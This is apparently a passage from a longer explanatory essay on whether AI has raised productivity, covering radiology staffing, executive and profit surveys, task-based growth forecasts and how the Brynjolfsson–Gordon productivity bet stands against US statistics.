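Three months earlier, Lohr had reported on radiologists in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Lohr visited the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where the radiology staff had grown 55% since that prediction, to more than 400.

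The clinic's radiology department had a 40-person AI team, and the clinic as a whole was using more than 250 AI models. Some sharpened images or marked the ones most likely to show an abnormal growth. Another searched scans for blood clots, even when the doctor had ordered them for another reason.

Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist who specializes in kidneys, helped design a tool that measures kidney volume. Kidney growth, combined with cysts, can predict failing function before blood tests do. She used to measure the volume largely by hand on the screen, and the results varied. Now she clicks an icon and gets a consistent measurement at once, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination.

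Besides measuring, radiologists work out what a finding means for a particular patient, advise surgeons and other doctors, and write reports. Most AI tools in 2025 looked for one thing each, and Potretzke said she wasn't ready to hand over the interpretation to them. In The Pennsylvania Gazette article *Premature Autopsy*, John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, said the people predicting the end of the profession had understood computer vision but not radiology.

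The number of radiologists a clinic needs also depends on how much work there is. If AI had cut the average time per case by 10% and the caseload had grown 72%, the clinic would still have needed 55% more radiologists. AI can add to the caseload, because someone has to check the unexpected clots it finds. Lohr's article shows that faster tasks don't have to mean fewer jobs, but it gives no count of scans, so readers can't tell from it how much AI raised radiologists' productivity.

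Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that within a few years radiologists working with AI would interpret most medical images, and that this would make them far more efficient.

### Asking executives about productivity

A better survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), appeared six months after Lohr's August article. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked directly about productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee, and used established business panels, three of them run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and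 don't pay them. These precautions matter because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one estimate cited in the paper.

Among these companies, 69% used AI of some kind, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. To calculate an average, the economists counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and treated losses the same way. The average gain was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. It would be roughly the same if one company in nine had gained 2.5% and the rest nothing.

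This agrees with the profit surveys and is harder to dismiss, since lower prices don't reduce the volume of sales. But the executives were giving estimates, may not have measured anything, and could easily have overlooked a gain of 1%. Light use is probably part of the explanation. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity much more over the next three years, by an average of 1.4%, and by 2.3% in the United States. Executives on these panels have a good record of forecasting their own companies' sales and employment a year ahead. They have no such record on AI, and companies have already overestimated how often it would shrink their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. A year later,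 only 14% reported that it had.

### How many companies use AI?

Estimates of adoption vary widely. In the same survey, 78% of American companies used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure was 18% of businesses in December 2025, and this was expected to rise to 21% over the following six months. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording and the mix of companies. The executives they surveyed chose from a list that included robotics and machine learning as well as chatbots, which probably prompted some to remember uses they would otherwise have left out.

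In February 2024, 5% of businesses in the Census survey used AI, but they employed 9% of workers, so they were larger than average. The Census figure is therefore a better guide to how many businesses use AI than to how much of the economy those businesses represent. Neither survey's adoption figure measures how intensively companies use AI.

### Company profits in 2026

McKinsey repeated its survey in May and June 2026, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% attributed at least some operating profit to AI. The previous year's report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gave 39%, so the share had not grown, although more organizations had moved beyond trials. The 37% is not comparable with the 2024 result in Lohr's article, and the difference does not show that AI's payoff had spread, because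 the earlier question covered only generative AI and asked about a "tangible" effect.

The accounting firm PwC found similar results in a separate survey of 4,454 chief executives. People Matters reported that 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12% had seen both.

Among McKinsey's respondents who used AI at work, 80% said it had improved their own productivity, a far better result than their organizations' accounts showed. They may have overestimated the gains, or the gains may have been real but too small or too scattered to affect company profits. The JPMorgan arithmetic shows how real gains could leave profits unchanged.

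Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at the 6% of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits Brynjolfsson's argument about reorganization. But the group had only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

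In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, went further, writing in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. He used company accounts rather than opinions to compare the seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, with the other 493 in the S&P 500. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising for the seven and flat for the rest, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the Magnificent Seven between early 2023 and early 2026 and stayed near 10% at the others, according to figures Slok gave in July (Fortune, 2026).

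These data fit Lohr's observation that suppliers were the main winners, but they don't establish that the payoff elsewhere was zero. Margins also depend on wages, interest rates and the price of materials, and nobody knows what they would have been without AI. Revenue per worker can understate gains in output when prices fall. In the table above, when rivals force the price of a report down to $42, revenue per hour rises only 5%, from $50 to $52.50, although workers write 25% more reports. If Slok adjusted for general inflation rather than each industry's own prices, his measure would miss most of such a gain.

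Slok also wrote that mainstream companies were pulling back and treating AI as a cost that weighs on margins. A few months earlier, one in five of McKinsey's respondents had said that operating costs were limiting their organization's use of AI, but 60% expected to invest more over the next year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, still expected the investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy.

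## Growth forecasts and the bet, checked against national statistics

The target date for one of the growth estimates in Lohr's articles has already passed. In 2022, he cited a 2021 McKinsey estimate that income per person would be $3,500 higher by 2024 if productivity grew by an extra percentage point a year.

Roughly half of that extra growth occurred. US nonfarm business labor productivity grew about 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, calculated from the indexes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is 0.6 points faster than the 1.5% a year of 2007–19, and by McKinsey's arithmetic it would be worth about $2,100 per person. Compared with the 1% a year that Lohr gave for the decade before the pandemic, growth increased by the full extra point. The 1.5% baseline is probably fairer because it comes from the same revised data as the 2.1%.

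Income per person is also an average, and workers have received a shrinking share of income. Their share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the lowest since records began in 1947. Wells Fargo economist Nicole Cervi said in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that workers didn't seem to be the ones benefiting from the strong productivity growth.

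McKinsey's figure covered faster growth from any source. Forecasts of AI's contribution alone come from economists' papers, not Lohr's 2022 article, and they differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Forecasting AI's effect from tasks

Many of these forecasts start from a simple formula for total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average cost saving on that work

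If AI affects a tenth of all work, measured by its cost, and makes that work 20% cheaper, total factor productivity rises 2%. If this takes ten years, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, got a much smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of tasks and that within ten years it would be worth its cost in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that AI would save 27% of labor costs on these tasks by averaging the results of two experiments, one of them an early version of the call center study. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought the true figure was probably lower, because the experiments covered tasks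 that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), but took a range of values from other research. Their results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. They got 0.8 to 1.3 points in a separate calculation based on how much earlier technologies such as electricity had raised growth.

Fairly ordinary changes to the inputs can produce a gap this large. Only the top row of the table below is a published forecast. Each later row adds one change to the row above it.

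| | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those worth the cost | Cost saving | TFP gain (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.07 |
| AI is worth its cost in all of these tasks | 20% | 100% | 15% | 0.30 |
| AI can help with twice as many tasks | 40% | 100% | 15% | 0.60 |
| The saving doubles | 40% | 100% | 30% | 1.20 |

Acemoglu's weakest input is also the one that makes the most difference: the share of tasks worth the cost, which he puts at 23%. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom software, while a company can start using a chatbot almost at once. AI has also become much cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. Acemoglu's estimate of the tasks AI can help with is also dated, since it came from judgments about 2023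 models. His forecast now looks too low, though correcting the 23% alone couldn't raise it above 0.3 points a year. For the forecast to get near Aghion and Bunel's median, AI must also reach more of the economy or save more on each task. Gordon's main argument was that AI won't reach that far.

The formula covers only existing work that becomes cheaper. It leaves out new products and faster research, which matter most to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), two of whom took part in the earlier debate about mismeasurement. They compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but growth returned to its old rate once everyone had one. The dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope did so by improving research. They argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope,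 although they expect companies to take a long time to absorb it.

Some evidence already supports the comparison with the microscope. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools are directly speeding up research, and their examples include work on proteins and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move. But a proof doesn't raise output per hour until somebody uses it to make something, and most proofs never lead to a product. A drug based on a newly understood protein can take a decade to reach patients. If Baily and colleagues are right, much of the gain could arrive after the ten years that Acemoglu's forecast covers.

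### The terms of the bet

Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Gordon if growth in US private nonfarm business productivity averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The terms appear in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a newsletter post by one of Brynjolfsson's friends and co-authors, who admits in the opening line that the title should have said "probably here". The two economists registered the $400 bet on the website Long Bets, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he considered it "more of a reputational bet".

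Brynjolfsson can win the bet even if US productivity grows more slowly than its average of 2.1% a year since 1947. But he was losing in 2022, when Lohr reported growth of about 1% a year since the start of the pandemic.

### Where the bet stands

He is now well ahead. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew 3.7% and hours worked only 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the official November 5 release. That brought average productivity growth since the end of 2019 to 2.2% a year.

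The bet covers ten years, so an average of 1.8% a year requires about 18 percentage points of growth. Compounding changes these sums very little. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year over the first six and three quarter years, for a total of 14.85 points, which leaves 3.15 points for the last three and a quarter years. Gordon wins only if growth averages about 1% a year or less from now on.

| Average growth from late 2026 through 2029 | Ten-year average | Winner |
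|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.65% | Gordon |
| 1.0% | 1.81% | Brynjolfsson, barely |
| 1.5% (the pace of 2007–19) | 1.97% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2% (the pace since 2019) | 2.20% | Brynjolfsson |

A return to the weak productivity growth of 2007–19 wouldn't be enough for Gordon to win the bet. A year of no growth would let him win only if growth then stayed at or below 1.4% for the rest of the decade.

Brynjolfsson is the strong favorite, but revisions to the data could still help Gordon. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because it found that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. The average was down to 2.1% by August and back at 2.2% in the November release. Even small revisions matter because they apply to nearly seven years of growth, and Gordon has only about three left. If the average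 fell back to 2.0%, he would need future growth of about 1.4% or less, close to the pre-pandemic rate, instead of 1%.

### Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase"

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson went further, arguing in the Financial Times that the American economy was moving from years of investment in AI into a "harvest phase", when the earlier spending starts to pay off. According to a summary by SmarterX, a company that publishes and teaches about AI, he put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He also noted that statisticians had cut their estimate of payroll growth by 403,000 jobs, while the economy had grown at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter.

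He was writing before the official productivity figure for the full year came out. The first one, in March, was close to his, with growth of 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. By August, revisions had reduced it to 2.5%. Another common method compares the average for the whole of 2025 with the average for 2024, and gives a lower result:

| US nonfarm business productivity growth, as of August 2026 | 2024 | 2025 |
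|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual average | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Productivity growth picked up slightly in 2025 by one method and slowed sharply by the other, so the year is a poor candidate for when AI's productivity gains began. Brynjolfsson's figure of 3.7% economic growth in the fourth quarter has held up even less well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that business output, about 77% of the economy, grew at a rate of only 1.5% in that quarter. For the whole economy to have grown 3.7%, the rest of it, mostly government, nonprofits and housing, would have had to grow about 11%.

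He was right about the payrolls. The lower job numbers meant fewer hours worked for the same output, which is why the official productivity figures rose in March. But productivity growth didn't take off afterward. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, it was 2.1% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which is exactly the average since 1947.

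Later revisions could also move in his favor, as they did once before. In *The AI Moment*, Daly (2026) recalls that when she started her career in the mid-1990s at the San Francisco Fed, which she now leads, companies were spending heavily on computers. The official data for 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, but revised data later showed that the acceleration had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then Fed chairman, distrusted the official numbers and looked instead at what individual companies were doing, such as retailers using software to keep less stock in their warehouses. Lohr's 1999 article reported that the economists were changing their minds, about four years after the acceleration started.

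### Did AI cause the pickup?

Productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than it did before. Syverson, who had tested the mismeasurement explanation ten years earlier, examined AI's role in this in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization in Washington. He put growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. That is still slower than in the 1995–2004 boom, but if it continued for a decade, income per person would end up about 7% higher than at the old pace.

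AI is unlikely to have started the pickup in productivity growth, which began several months before ChatGPT came out, when spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy. Syverson points out that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often during the pandemic, which fits the dates better. Both changes can raise productivity by moving workers to companies that make better use of them. Carollo and colleagues also concluded that the pickup mostly predates generative AI.

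That argument doesn't rule out a contribution from AI since then. By 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment figures, and more companies were using the technology. Something else could have started the acceleration, and AI could now be helping to sustain it. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer growth stays at this faster pace.

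Syverson also compared industries, because if AI were already raising productivity, growth should have sped up most in the industries that use it most. He calculated how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25, then compared that change with the share of companies in the sector that used AI, giving more weight to larger employers. Sectors with more AI use tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could easily be chance.

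Retailing was largely responsible for this result, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retailing, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be chance. Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry from such a small group is risky. Retailing is particularly awkward to drop because it is a large sector, and something other than AI must have been raising its productivity, which may have helped other industries too. Even a strong correlation would leave doubt about the cause, because the heaviest users of AI, which are information, finance and professional services, differ from construction and restaurants in many other ways.

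The company surveys also suggest a small effect. In the four-country survey, executives' answers implied a gain of about 0.1% a year, which would explain roughly a seventh of the American pickup of about 0.7 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's median forecast of 0.68 points would explain nearly all of it, but it is a prediction for a decade that had barely begun when the pickup started.

Some of the recent growth may also come from companies working their existing staff and machines harder. A restaurant that loses a waiter and doesn't replace him will serve more meals per hour worked, at least until the remaining staff tire. Economists at the San Francisco Fed publish a version of TFP that adjusts for this, because such gains tend to disappear when companies start hiring again. Hiring was weak in 2026, and Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace that growth in total hours worked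 was slowing while output stayed strong. Overwork could explain part of a good quarter or even a good year, but it's a less convincing explanation for four years of faster growth.

In February, Daly found that most studies of the whole economy showed little sign of an effect from AI. She thought it might be too early to see one, but she also took seriously the possibility that generative AI is useful without leading companies to reorganize. Her example was banks that use it to review loan documents and check finished applications, which saves time and money but leaves the way they make loans much the same.

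The productivity J-curve doesn't settle the matter either, because it could mean that the statistics now understate productivity growth or that they overstate it. If they overstate it, part of Brynjolfsson's harvest would not be real. Syverson thinks it is too early to know very precisely where the economy is on the curve.

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office for the first time included a productivity boost from AI in the forecasts that Congress uses for its budgets. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that politicians are counting on these gains to offset the cost of trade barriers and limits on immigration. If the gains don't come, those policies will cost more than politicians have claimed.

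The bet won't resolve any of this, because its terms don't mention AI. If productivity growth now fell back to its 2007–19 pace and stayed there, Brynjolfsson would still win, with a ten-year average just under 2%. Gordon would then owe the $400 even if he were right that AI is a minor invention.
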